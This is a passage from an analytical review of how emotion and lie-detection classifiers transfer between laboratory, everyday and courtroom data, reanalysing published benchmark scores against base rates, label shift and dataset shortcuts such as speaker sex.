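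They first trained the network on each dataset alone and tested it on the other eleven, giving 132 ordered pairs. Average accuracy was 76.4% within a dataset and 42.0% across the pairs, compared with 14.3% for random guessing among seven classes. They then trained on five datasets from one setting, and then on all eleven non-target datasets. With eleven sources, the average rose to 65.6%, ranging from 34.6% on GEMEP to 88.6% on CK+. A training method designed for domain generalisation improved this average by less than 0.1 points.

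Averaging their published scores by setting gives the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Trained on | One source, laboratory targets | One source, everyday targets | Five sources, laboratory targets | Five sources, everyday targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory data | 39.7 | 32.9 | 59.6 | 44.3 |
| Everyday data | 46.2 | 49.9 | 63.8 | 63.8 |

With one source, transfer from everyday to laboratory data scores 13 points higher than the reverse. Models trained on the target data itself average 85.2% on laboratory data and 67.5% on everyday data. As a fraction of those scores, transfer from everyday to laboratory data is still ahead, at 0.54 against 0.49. Measured in points, however, it falls further below the target's own model, by 39 points against 35 for the reverse. These two measures also disagreed for PlantVillage and PlantDoc.

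Class balance makes the laboratory-to-field scores look better than they are. Always answering "happy" would score about 67% on EmotioNet and 39% on RAF-DB, and always answering "neutral" would score 41% on Aff-Wild2. Classifiers trained on a single laboratory dataset averaged 54%, 37% and 24% on these three sets. On the laboratory sets, a constant guess scores between 14% and 30%. Part of the shortfall is due to label shift. A classifier trained on equal numbers of each expression does not learn to favour happy faces, so its accuracy may understate what it has learned.

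For all twelve targets, the best five-source model was one trained on everyday images, although the team had expected models to do best on targets from their own setting. The result is clear on everyday faces, where the average lead was almost 20 points. It is much weaker on laboratory faces, because each laboratory target had six everyday-trained models (one for each everyday set left out) and only one laboratory-trained model, which gave everyday training six chances to produce the best score. Against the average of the six, laboratory training is slightly ahead on CK+ and KDEF and level on JAFFE. The test sets are also small. JAFFE's has 22 images, so one face changes the score by 4.5 points.

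Suresh and colleagues also tested three commercial services: Amazon Rekognition, Face++ and Microsoft Azure. They averaged about 25 points below the models trained on the target dataset. Some of that gap is unrelated to reading expressions, because Rekognition had no neutral class and Face++ failed to find a face in 67.9% of the FER-2013 test images.

### How much of the result is dataset size

Suresh and colleagues note that their central finding could come from dataset size alone, because the everyday datasets are larger. They fitted a statistical model to all the cross-dataset scores and found that a tenfold increase in training images was associated with a gain of 10.2 points (95% confidence interval 8.7 to 11.7). This estimate cannot separate the effect of size from that of setting, because the largest datasets all consist of everyday images.

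Among the six everyday sources alone, which holds the setting constant, a straight line through the average scores on laboratory faces still rises by about nine points per tenfold increase in training images. The typical everyday set has about 22 times as many training images as the typical laboratory set, so at that rate it should lead by about 12 points on laboratory faces. It leads by only 6.5, so everyday images appear to transfer to laboratory faces less well than expected from their number. This estimate is rough because it relies on only six sources.

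AffectNet supplies 80% of all the everyday training images. In the five-source results, the everyday mixtures that include AffectNet average 65.1% on laboratory faces, while the one without it averages 57.1% despite having 55,071 images. The laboratory mixtures average 59.6% with fewer than 3,000 images.

The laboratory set IASLab has more images than the everyday sets EmotioNet and SFEW, although Suresh and colleagues write that all the everyday sets are larger than the laboratory ones. These three sets are similar in size to KDEF, another laboratory set. The table gives the average accuracy of classifiers trained on each of these four sets and tested on the other eight.

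| Source | Training images | Four laboratory targets | Four everyday targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (laboratory) | 784 | 45.7 | 33.6 |
| IASLab (laboratory) | 1,152 | 44.0 | 33.7 |
| EmotioNet (everyday) | 912 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| SFEW (everyday) | 743 | 30.4 | 39.8 |

At this size, each kind of source does better on its own kind of target. EmotioNet is a flawed comparison because it has no neutral faces, so its classifier gets every neutral test image wrong. KDEF and SFEW are a fairer comparison because both have all seven classes and almost the same number of images. The classifier trained on KDEF does 15 points better on laboratory faces, and the one trained on SFEW does six points better on everyday faces. Similarity of setting therefore seems to matter, but the size of the everyday datasets hides its effect in the full study.

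The two directions still differ when the datasets are the same size. A classifier trained on KDEF scores 24.6% on SFEW, while one trained on SFEW scores 44.1% on KDEF. A constant guess scores about 20% on SFEW and 14% on KDEF. Counting only the points above a constant guess, the KDEF classifier achieves 19% of what SFEW's own model does, and the SFEW classifier achieves 39% of what KDEF's own model does. For IASLab and SFEW, the figures are 7% and 36%. The relative scores for KDEF and SFEW, 0.54 and 0.49, hide this difference because they include the points a constant guess would earn. They make the gap seem to arise only because SFEW is hard, since its own model reaches just 45.7%. In both pairs, transfer from film frames to posed faces works better than the reverse. However, both pairs use SFEW as the everyday dataset, and its images show actors.

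The number of images is also an imperfect measure of how much a dataset contains. Aff-Wild2 has 14,891 training images and RAF-DB has 9,816, but classifiers trained on Aff-Wild2 average 35.0% on laboratory faces, compared with 55.8% for those trained on RAF-DB. The Aff-Wild2 images are frames from YouTube reaction videos, so many of them show the same person a second or so apart.

### Later comparisons

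Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues (2025) ran a larger benchmark, *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, in which they trained two newer networks on each of 24 datasets and tested every model on all of them. Models trained on AffectNet again transferred best, with an average F1 of 0.61 on the other datasets, followed by those trained on FER-2013, with 0.50. On MMI, a laboratory dataset, the AffectNet models even outscored models trained on MMI itself. The researchers advise developers to prioritize dataset size over label quality.

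They did not equalise dataset size either, but some of the datasets are similar enough in size to compare. KDEF, with at most 4,900 images, averaged 0.455 as a source. The web collections NHFI (5,558 images) and ExpW (91,793 images) averaged 0.477 and 0.478. The advantage of everyday data over KDEF is therefore small outside the two best sources. Most of the 24 test sets come from laboratories, which probably helps KDEF.

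Gaya-Morey and colleagues also warn that web datasets may share images, because their makers searched the same sources. Such duplicates could have inflated transfer between datasets of everyday images in the twelve-dataset study, which included FER-2013 and AffectNet, both collected through web searches.

Large asymmetries also occur between two everyday datasets. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, cross-tested three recent networks on AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW. The best network, POSTER++, was 75% accurate when trained on AffectNet and tested on RAF-DB, but 49% accurate in the other direction. This 26-point difference is twice the average difference between laboratory and everyday data in the twelve-dataset study. Most of it arises because AffectNet is the harder test set. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the network reaches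 92% on RAF-DB but only 67% on AffectNet. The relative transfer scores in macro-F1 are nearly symmetric, at 0.72 and 0.70.

Researchers can also measure how hard a target is by testing a large general-purpose model without first training it on either kind of dataset. *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions* (2025) reports such results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model. Its average recall per class was 75% on CK+ and 62% on JAFFE, both laboratory sets, compared with 68% on RAF-DB, 53% on AffectNet and 48% on SFEW. The laboratory sets were about 12 points easier on average, similar to the 13-point difference between directions in the twelve-dataset study. The two differences are based on different measures and partly different datasets, and Gemini may have seen some of these images in pretraining. Still, the results suggest that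 easier targets could account for much of the raw asymmetry.

Human observers also recognised posed expressions better than spontaneous ones in *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, and software confused expressions in much the same way as they did. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) found that most of the eight products did worse on spontaneous expressions. A classifier's lower score on spontaneous faces is therefore not by itself evidence that it learned the wrong features from posed ones.

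### Whether the labels mean the same thing

The label "anger" on a posed face means that the person was asked to look angry, while on an everyday face it means that an annotator took the expression for anger. Neither label records what the person felt. If the same face would get a different label in each setting, moving from one setting to the other involves concept shift.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether faces reveal emotions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett explains that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are not. If 5% of the people in a set of photographs are angry, and 5% of the others are scowling for some other reason, then only 21% of the scowling people are angry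 (0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, out of 0.0125 + 0.0475 = 0.06). In a laboratory set where actors scowl only for anger, the figure is 100%.

Psychologists disagree about how strongly emotions are linked to their predicted facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies that had measured full expressions and found an average effect size of 0.13 for the co-occurrence of an emotion with its predicted face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) summarises a broader set of 76 studies, in which the average correlation was 0.31 and the predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes. A reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that their data show a substantial association,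 larger than 76% of the average effects from earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. Both sides can be right, because an effect that is large by the standards of social psychology can still be far too weak to label individual photographs. A correlation of 0.31, for example, accounts for about a tenth of the variance.

Two recent experiments show how far labels based on the intended emotion can diverge from labels based on the face. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025), speakers were assigned conditions meant to make them angry, joyful or sad. They reported the most anger in the anger condition, but the anger measured on their faces did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.605). In *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025), videos of faces were labelled by the kind of material the participants were responding to, and ten judges then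 chose among the five categories. The judges recognised fear in 19% of cases and disgust in 44%, while guessing would give 20%. If annotators had labelled these faces by eye, as they do for everyday datasets, most of the fear videos would have received a different label.

Finer emotion categories make agreement even harder. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a set of 2,500 generated portraits that four psychology experts rated for 40 emotions. The experts agreed little on most of the emotions.

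Because of these problems, a classifier that scored equally well on posed and everyday faces could still be wrong about who is angry. It would have learned features that actors and annotators both associate with anger. Microsoft withdrew Azure's emotion recognition service in June 2022, while Suresh and colleagues were still testing it. The company gave a related reason, saying it could not generalise the link between facial expression and emotional state across uses, regions and demographic groups.

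## Emotion from skin and pulse signals in three settings

Sweating and pulse are harder to fake than a smile, so many researchers hope that a wristband will reveal emotion more directly than a photograph of a face. In their FEEL benchmark, Singh and colleagues used 19 datasets of skin and pulse recordings to test transfer. The datasets cover three settings: the laboratory, constrained elicitation, and the real world.

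### What the sensors and labels record

Electrodermal activity is the electrical conductance of the skin, which rises when the sweat glands become active. According to *Wearable-Based Emotion Recognition Using Electrocardiogram and Galvanic Skin Response and Instrumentation Audit* (Kosal Bulbul, Irfan and colleagues, 2026), it reflects activation of the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort or danger. The signal has a slowly changing baseline with short peaks on top. Photoplethysmography measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how the reflection changes as blood arrives with each heartbeat. Software then calculates the heart rate and how much the time between beats varies.

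Both signals also respond to heat, movement and a loose strap, so a fright and a flight of stairs can look similar.

Researchers often place emotions on two scales, arousal (how activated a person is) and valence (how pleasant the feeling is). Fear has high arousal and negative valence, while contentment has low arousal and positive valence. FEEL divides arousal into high and low classes, and valence into positive and negative classes.

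### Nineteen datasets with two labels

The team cut the recordings into segments, usually one per task, or about an hour long where there were no tasks. Eighteen of the datasets fall into three groups.

| Setting | Datasets | Segments | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 11 | 13,317 | Film clips, mental arithmetic, memory tests |
| Constrained elicitation | 3 | 1,559 | Mock job interviews, lifting a chair, cycling |
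| Real-world | 4 | 4,282 | Nurses' hospital shifts, university lectures, daily life |

The team put the last dataset, Unobtrusive, which covers both laboratory tasks and working from home, in its own group. DAPPER, which followed 88 people for five days, dominates the real-world group with 3,001 segments, while ADARP, a diary study of people with alcohol use disorder, supplies 17.

The original studies labelled their data in different ways, so Singh and colleagues wrote a conversion rule for each one. Where participants had rated their own arousal and valence, the team split the ratings into two classes. Otherwise, they inferred the labels from the task or from other questionnaires. In WESAD, a laboratory dataset, they labelled the stress test as high arousal and negative valence. They also labelled quiet reading as negative valence because participants may have been anxious about what came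 next. In ADARP, they labelled anxiety as high arousal but stress and feeling overwhelmed as low arousal, to balance the classes.

Two datasets in the constrained group have unusual labels. In ScientISST MOVE, running and jumping are high-arousal and negative, while greeting someone is high-arousal and positive. In the aerobic part of the Exercise dataset, cycling at up to 85 revolutions per minute is positive and faster cycling is negative. They make up 62% of the constrained segments, so a classifier trained on this group may partly learn to detect physical effort. The same label can therefore mean different things in different datasets. This is concept shift, which also occurs with the labels for posed and everyday faces.

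### How the team trained and tested the models

FEEL compares 16 models, counting each variant separately. Some use handcrafted features, such as the number of conductance peaks, with 15 from the skin signal and 36 from the pulse. These models include random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) and small neural networks. Other networks take the raw signal as input. The remaining seven models are based on contrastive language-signal pretraining (CLSP), which trains a network to match body signals with written descriptions of emotions. It was trained on a separate dataset of 37 people watching virtual-reality videos. One variant gets no further training (zero-shot) and assigns each segment to the class whose description fits best. The other six add a small network trained on 5%, 25% or 50% of the training data.

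For the transfer tests, the team kept nine trainable models: the random forest, LDA, a simple neural network on handcrafted features and the six fine-tuned CLSP variants. It trained each one on all the datasets in one group and tested it on the other two groups. For the scores within a setting, it used only the random forest and the simple network. It trained each on all but one of a group's datasets, tested it on the one left out, and averaged the results after leaving out each dataset in turn.

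The next two tables give the best F1 in each case. Each cell gives three scores, for the skin signal, the pulse signal and both together. The first table shows transfer for valence.

| Trained on | Tested on laboratory | Tested on constrained | Tested on real-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.54 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.64 / 0.76 |
| Constrained | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.70 / 0.88 |
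| Real-world | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.42 |
| None of these (zero-shot CLSP) | 0.67 / 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.79 / 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.50 / 0.49 |

The table for arousal has the same layout.

| Trained on | Tested on laboratory | Tested on constrained | Tested on real-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.69 / 0.72 |
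| Constrained | 0.56 / 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.65 / 0.59 / 0.73 |
| Real-world | 0.72 / 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.51 / 0.64 | 0.49 / 0.48 / 0.46 |
| None of these (zero-shot CLSP) | 0.58 / 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.74 / 0.27 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.31 / 0.52 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that transfer between settings is "asymmetric but promising". They judge that models trained on real-world data transfer well to the other settings, with an F1 of up to 0.79. Models trained on constrained data do best of all when tested on real-world data, with an F1 of 0.88. Models trained on laboratory data reach 0.76 but are less consistent, "possibly due to overfitting to controlled conditions".

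Even at face value, the tables give this reading only modest support. The best valence score is 0.79 when training on real-world data and testing on laboratory data, and 0.76 in the other direction. For arousal, the better direction depends on the signal. Real-world training scores higher with the skin signal (0.72 against 0.59), laboratory training scores higher with the pulse (0.69 against 0.57), and the two score almost the same when the signals are combined. Averaged over both targets and all three signals, the arousal scores for the three training sources are between 0.62 and 0.64.

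The choice of model matters about as much as the direction. Each cell shows the best score from nine models, as judged on the test data. For models trained on laboratory data and tested on real-world data, the nine valence scores on the skin signal range from 0.36 to 0.72. With only the random forest and the simple network included, the best valence scores on the three signals are 0.63, 0.69 and 0.69 from real-world to laboratory data, and 0.72, 0.60 and 0.76 from laboratory to real-world data, so laboratory training is ahead on two of the three.

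### Which F1 the scores use

An F1 of 0.79 could be strong or worthless, depending on which class it describes and how common that class is. Singh and colleagues do not define their F1, but their supplementary results show which class it describes. On LAUREATE, the dataset from university lectures, several CLSP variants have a valence accuracy of 72.32% and an F1 of exactly zero. By the team's counts, 703 of LAUREATE's 972 segments are positive, which is also 72.32%. These models must have labelled every segment positive, and their F1 can only be zero if it describes the negative class. By the same reasoning, the arousal F1 describes the high-arousal class and is not the macro-F1.

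In MAUS, a laboratory dataset of memory tests, the arousal and valence labels both divide the segments into easy and hard tests. A random forest using the skin signal therefore has the same accuracy on both tasks, 71.02%, but its F1 is 0.79 for arousal and 0.49 for valence. F1 differs because it is calculated for one class, which makes up two thirds of the segments for arousal and one third for valence.

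The MAUS data also suggest that the team reversed the valence headings in its class counts. By the team's rule, the easy tests are both low-arousal and positive, so these two counts should match, but the team lists 176 low-arousal segments and 352 positive ones. The same error appears in the counts for Emognition, another laboratory dataset. Four of its eleven conditions count as positive, which would be about 169 of its 464 segments, but the team lists 169 as negative. If the headings are reversed, the class called "negative" here is the positive one. The calculations below would not change, because they depend only on how common the scored class is.

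### What a constant guess would score

The baselines below come from each group's class counts and the constant-guess formula 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of the scored class.

| Test group | Negative valence | F1 of always "negative" | High arousal | F1 of always "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 53% | 0.69 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Constrained | 66% | 0.79 | 62% | 0.76 |
| Real-world | 70% | 0.83 | 73% | 0.84 |

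Laboratory models' best valence score on real-world data, 0.76, is therefore lower than a constant guess would get. Every transfer score on constrained data, for both valence and arousal, is also below the constant guess. Of the 36 transfer scores between settings, only five are clearly above it. Four are for real-world models tested on laboratory data: 0.79 twice for valence, and 0.72 and 0.71 for arousal. The fifth is the 0.88 for models trained on constrained data and tested on real-world data.

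A model that scores below the constant guess may still have learned something, because always answering "negative" is close to the best strategy for this F1, and a model that tries to find the positive segments will lose points. But the comparison shows that scores in the 0.70s are not evidence of good transfer. If the scores had been macro-F1, the constant guess on real-world valence would have scored only 0.41, and 0.76 would have been impressive.

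The scored class is more common in the real-world data, so base rates alone would make transfer to that data look better than transfer to laboratory data. The published valence scores instead show better transfer to laboratory data. Models trained on real-world data beat the constant guess on laboratory data by 0.10, while models trained on laboratory data score 0.07 below it on real-world data. On these figures, correcting for base rates would strengthen the case for real-world training.

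### Two test sets that may have been switched

The 0.79 from real-world to laboratory data, however, does not fit the class counts. If a classifier has accuracy A and F1 score F, its true positives make up a fixed share of the test set:

TP = F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F)).

The better of the two results has an accuracy of 67.03%, so TP = 0.79 × 0.3297 / 0.42 = 0.62. At least 62% of the test segments would therefore have to be negative, or 60% allowing for rounding, but only 53% of the laboratory segments are. The arousal scores of 0.72 and 0.71 have the same problem, since both would require more high-arousal segments than the laboratory group contains.

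The most likely explanation is that the laboratory and constrained test sets were swapped in some of the tables. On the skin signal, the CLSP models trained on real-world data have valence accuracies of 64% to 67% on the data labeled laboratory and 51% to 54% on the data labeled constrained. The pattern is reversed for the random forest (53% on laboratory data and 64% on constrained data) and the zero-shot model (54% and 66%). The supplement contains other copying errors. For the pulse signal, three models have identical scores in both directions of transfer between self-reported and task-based labels.

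If the CLSP results for the skin and combined signals are switched back, the best valence scores from real-world to laboratory data become 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess. The arousal scores of 0.72 and 0.71 fall to 0.62 and 0.64, at or below the constant guess. Laboratory models would then have the higher raw valence score on two of the three signals. The switch is an inference that only the team's code or a rerun could confirm. Whatever the cause, the 0.79 is inconsistent with the team's own counts of the laboratory data.

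Balanced accuracy is a better measure here. It is the average of the shares of negative and positive segments that a model classifies correctly, so any constant guess scores 50%. The published figures are enough to estimate it. When trained on laboratory data and tested on real-world data, the random forest using the skin signal has an accuracy of 61.26% and an F1 of 0.72. Correctly classified negative segments therefore make up 49.8% of all segments, which is 71% of the negative ones. Correctly classified positive segments make up 11.5% of all segments, or 39% of the positive ones. This gives a balanced accuracy of 55%. The next table gives estimates for all six directions, using the random forest because its results are consistent with the labels in the test sets.

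| Direction | Accuracy | F1 | F1 of always "negative" | Estimated balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to constrained | 64% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 54% |
| Real-world to constrained | 64% | 0.76 | 0.79 | 54% |
| Laboratory to real-world | 61% | 0.72 | 0.83 | 55% |
| Constrained to real-world | 65% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 56% |
| Constrained to laboratory | 52% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 51% |
| Real-world to laboratory | 53% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 52% |

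The F1 scores depend almost entirely on the target, at 0.63 on laboratory data and 0.72 to 0.76 on the other two groups. Balanced accuracy is between 51% and 56% in every direction, little better than chance. The small asymmetry between laboratory and real-world data favours the model trained on laboratory data, by about three points.

These estimates are rough because they assume that the test sets match the class counts, and a few results for other models are inconsistent with those counts. The first two rows in the original also agree to two decimal places, which may be a coincidence or another copying error.

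### Constrained data as a training set

The 0.88 from constrained to real-world data is the highest score in either table and suggests that semi-realistic tasks are good training for real life, but its lead over the constant guess is at most about 0.04. Singh and colleagues attribute the score to well-structured tasks with moderate variability. A random forest reached it using both signals, with an accuracy of 79.54%. By the formula above, at least 72% of the test segments must then have been negative, which is why the lead is so small. The class counts give 70%, but the slightly higher share is plausible because the combined data seem to contain a somewhat different set of segments. For example, always answering "positive" on LAUREATE has an accuracy of 75.74% in the combined data instead of 72.32%.

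A model could get such a lead without detecting emotion. DAPPER is 90% negative, while the other three real-world datasets together are 75% positive. A classifier that labelled every DAPPER segment "negative" and everything else "positive" would have an accuracy of 85% and an F1 of 0.90, above the best transfer score between settings. It would only need to distinguish DAPPER's recordings, which come from a custom wristband that no other dataset used. The team rescaled the features for each participant, which removes some differences between devices but perhaps not all. Separate scores for the four datasets would show whether the forest did more than tell DAPPER apart from the others.

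The result also depends on the signals. Constrained training scores 0.76 on the skin signal and 0.70 on the pulse, both below the constant guess. For arousal, its best score on real-world data is 0.73, compared with 0.84 for the constant guess. FEEL has only three constrained datasets, two of them largely about physical activity, so we cannot tell from it whether constrained elicitation is a good source in general.

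### Why scores within a setting are lower

In FEEL, models almost always do worse in the setting they were trained on than in other settings, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Models trained on real-world data score about 0.41 on valence in other real-world datasets, while models trained on laboratory data score up to 0.76 on the same group. Singh and colleagues suggest that real-world data vary a great deal, which is probably true, but the two figures are not comparable.

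Having fewer models to choose from explains little of the gap. Laboratory models still reach 0.72 on the skin signal and 0.76 on both signals when the choice is limited to the random forest and the simple network.

The difference in averaging explains much more. The scores between settings appear to pool all the segments of a group, so DAPPER counts for 70% of the real-world result. The scores within a setting average over datasets, so DAPPER and ADARP each count for a quarter, although ADARP has only 17 segments. The zero-shot model is the same in both calculations, so it shows how large the effect is. With the skin signal, its valence F1 is 0.85 on DAPPER, 0.62 on NURSE, 0.30 on ADARP and zero on LAUREATE, for an average of 0.44. (The NURSE figure duplicates that of another dataset and is probably an error; without it, the average is 0.38.) In the transfer table, it scores 0.77 on the group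 as a whole. The constant guess also drops, from 0.83 when pooled to 0.49 when averaged over datasets.

Leaving out one dataset at a time also creates an extreme label shift in the real-world group.

| Dataset left out | Negative in that dataset | Negative in the other three |
|---|---|---|
| DAPPER | 90% | 25% |
| LAUREATE | 28% | 83% |
| ADARP | 18% | 71% |
| NURSE | 15% | 74% |

In every case, the more common class in the training data is the less common one in the test data. A model that always predicted the more common training class would have an average F1 of 0.25. The team oversampled the rarer class when training on single datasets. Doing the same here would reduce the problem, but it would not remove any link the model had learned between a dataset's recording style and its usual label.

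The within-setting scores may even use a different version of F1 from the cross-setting scores. In a similar comparison by labelling method, a random forest has an accuracy of 70.32% on ForDigitStress, the dataset of mock job interviews, where 86% of segments are high-arousal. That should give an F1 of about 0.8 for the high-arousal class, but the published figure is 0.52. For valence in the constrained group, random forests trained within the group have an accuracy of 66% to 70%, compared with 60% to 65% for those trained in another setting. Their F1 scores are in the opposite order, at 0.63 to 0.65 for models trained within the group and 0.72 to 0.78 for those trained outside it. The low within-setting F1 scores are therefore not evidence that models work better in other settings than in their own.

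### Setting, device and labels

The groups differ in sensors and labels as well as setting. Most of the real-world segments come from DAPPER's wristband, and all the real-world labels are self-reports. The constrained group contains the only dataset that experts labelled. A difference in results between settings could therefore come from the sensors or the labels.

FEEL also compares datasets by device and by labelling method, but base rates complicate these results too. Models trained on other devices reach a valence F1 of up to 0.82 on DAPPER, the only dataset in the custom-wristband group, but a constant guess would score 0.95. On ForDigitStress, the only dataset with expert labels, models trained on self-reports score 0.87 for arousal, compared with 0.92 for a constant guess.

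The laboratory recordings are not always clean either. The team's software flagged all the pulse data in MAUS and in CASE, a laboratory dataset of film clips, as distorted by movement or poor contact, compared with 38% of DAPPER's. If laboratory models do fail elsewhere, clean laboratory signals may not be the reason.

### Testing the overfitting explanation

FEEL partly tests whether laboratory models overfit to controlled conditions, and its results look more like overfitting to individual datasets, each with its own tasks and labelling rule. Models that relied on features common to controlled conditions should do well in other laboratories, but when FEEL left out one laboratory dataset at a time, valence accuracy was between 47% and 54%. Within a single dataset, WESAD, the best model had a valence F1 of 0.98 on new participants.

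Unobtrusive, which the team left out of the transfer between settings, offers a cleaner test. Its 24 participants wore the same model of wristband and rated their mental workload and stress on the same scales during four hours of set tasks in the laboratory and four hours of their own work at home. Researchers could train one model on the laboratory half and one on the home half, with equal numbers of segments from each class, so that only the setting differed. They could then test both models on both halves, using participants left out of training. If the overfitting explanation is right, the laboratory model should match the home model in the laboratory but fall well behind it at home. With only 24 participants, the researchers would need to resample people, not segments, to see whether the difference was larger than chance.

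Testing whether more varied laboratory data would help requires more than one dataset. Researchers could train on one, three, six and then all eleven laboratory datasets, keeping the total number of segments and the class shares fixed, and test each model on each real-world dataset separately. If the problem is a narrow range of conditions in the training data, balanced accuracy on real-world data should rise with the number of laboratory datasets. If it stays near 50%, the cause is more likely to be the labels, or signals that carry too little information about valence in any setting.

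## Human lies in experiments, game shows and courtrooms

People detect lies only slightly better than chance. *Can lies be faked?* (Camara, Maul and colleagues, 2022) cites an average accuracy of 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers have tried to do better with classifiers trained on recordings of people lying and telling the truth. Lies with serious consequences matter most to courts and police but are hard to record, so most training data comes from volunteers and television guests with little to lose. A classifier trained on their lies is useful to a court only if it also works on lies with serious consequences.

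### How researchers know who lied

Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, describe five video datasets that many of these studies share.

| Dataset | Where | Clips | Speakers | Lies | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MU3D | Laboratory | 320 | 80 | 160 | The researcher's instruction |
| Bag of Lies | Laboratory | 325 | 35 | 162 | The speaker's own choice |
| Box of Lies | US talk show | 1,049 | 26 | 862 | The rules of the game |
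| DOLOS | UK comedy game show | 1,675 | 213 | 899 | The rules of the game |
| Real-life Trial | Courtroom | 121 | 56 | 61 | A verdict or exoneration |

In MU3D, each volunteer talks about someone they like and someone they dislike, each once honestly and once pretending to feel the opposite. In Bag of Lies, volunteers describe pictures and decide for themselves when to lie. In Box of Lies, the host and a guest take turns describing an object that the other cannot see. Anyone can check the descriptions in Bag of Lies and Box of Lies against the picture or object, but the MU3D labels depend on the volunteers having followed instructions.

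Real-life Trial had no such check. It labelled statements deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. But a verdict on the charge doesn't establish whether each statement was true, and a guilty defendant can say many true things in a clip of average length, 28 seconds. If a defendant's manner sways jurors, a classifier trained on verdicts may also learn what makes jurors suspicious. Moving from assigned lies to verdicts therefore changes what the labels mean (concept shift), as well as the speakers and cameras.

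*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) graded the labels in 289 reports on detecting lies from text. Only 36 reports used statements that could be fully checked. Another 110 relied on participants following an instruction to lie. The grading scheme counts labels based on court decisions as inferred.

### The first benchmark across settings

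Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, tested transfer among Real-life Trial, Bag of Lies, MU3D and Box of Lies. They used 108 of the courtroom clips. Their models used common audio and visual features, such as face images, facial movement measurements and the sound of the voice. In the single-source tests, they trained each model on one dataset and tested it on another. In the multi-source tests, they trained on several datasets and compared presenting them all together, in alternation and one after another. They also proposed a training method designed to make the audio and video parts of a model learn in the same direction.

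The researchers found that transfer worked best from the laboratory to the courtroom, with an accuracy of up to 69.16%, and less well in reverse. They attribute this to the cleaner laboratory data. By contrast, researchers working with leaf photographs usually blame clean laboratory backgrounds for poor transfer.

The 69.16% came from one model that used the raw sound wave, while the other six models in the same test scored between 44% and 53%. On average, the single-source models scored 54.4% from laboratory to courtroom and 52.0% from courtroom to laboratory. Both averages are close to guessing, and the asymmetry between them is 2.4 points. Without the top score, the laboratory-to-courtroom average falls by about a point, which roughly halves the asymmetry.

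The courtroom set is also the easiest for models trained on it, which reach up to 75.78%. The best models trained and tested on each laboratory set reach about 55% to 59%. The next table compares the average cross-domain scores with these best in-domain scores.

| Measure | Laboratory to courtroom | Courtroom to laboratory | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cross score | 54.4 | 52.0 | Laboratory to courtroom |
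| Gap to the target's own model | 21 | 3 to 7 | Courtroom to laboratory |
| Relative transfer score | 0.72 | 0.88 to 0.95 | Courtroom to laboratory |

On average, models trained on laboratory data fall 21 points short of the courtroom's own models when tested on courtroom data. This is evidence against clean laboratory data being the reason for good transfer, although the comparison is rough because it sets average models against the best ones. The high relative scores in the other direction don't show successful transfer either, because the laboratory sets' own models are so weak that a coin toss would have a relative score of at least 0.85.

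### Why the courtroom clips are easier for classifiers

Courtroom lies are not obviously easier to spot. Camara and colleagues report that three people who judged the clips from the video alone were right 46.5% of the time. Classifiers may do better because they can use information about the speaker that has nothing to do with lying.

One such shortcut is sex. Mambreyan counted 76 clips of women, of which 64.5% are lies, and 45 clips of men, of which 26.7% are lies. Answering "lie" for every woman and "truth" for every man would therefore be right for 49 + 33 = 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%. In *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection* (2022), Mambreyan and Punskaya trained a classifier to recognise sex, then counted "woman" as "lie" and "man" as "truth". According to Camara and colleagues' summary, it reached 64.6%, compared with 57.4% for a similar classifier that used the same motion features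 without predicting sex.

Recognising the speaker is another shortcut. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Deception Detection in Videos*, point out that the dataset has fewer than 60 people, many of whom always lie or always tell the truth. A classifier can succeed by remembering faces if clips of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, so Wu and colleagues kept each person's clips in only one set. Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, who include the dataset's makers, later classified people instead of individual clips.

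Neither shortcut works in MU3D, where every speaker tells two truths and two lies. This may explain much of the difference between the in-domain scores. A model trained on courtroom clips could score 70% on them and still have learned nothing that helps on MU3D.

### How much 107 clips can show

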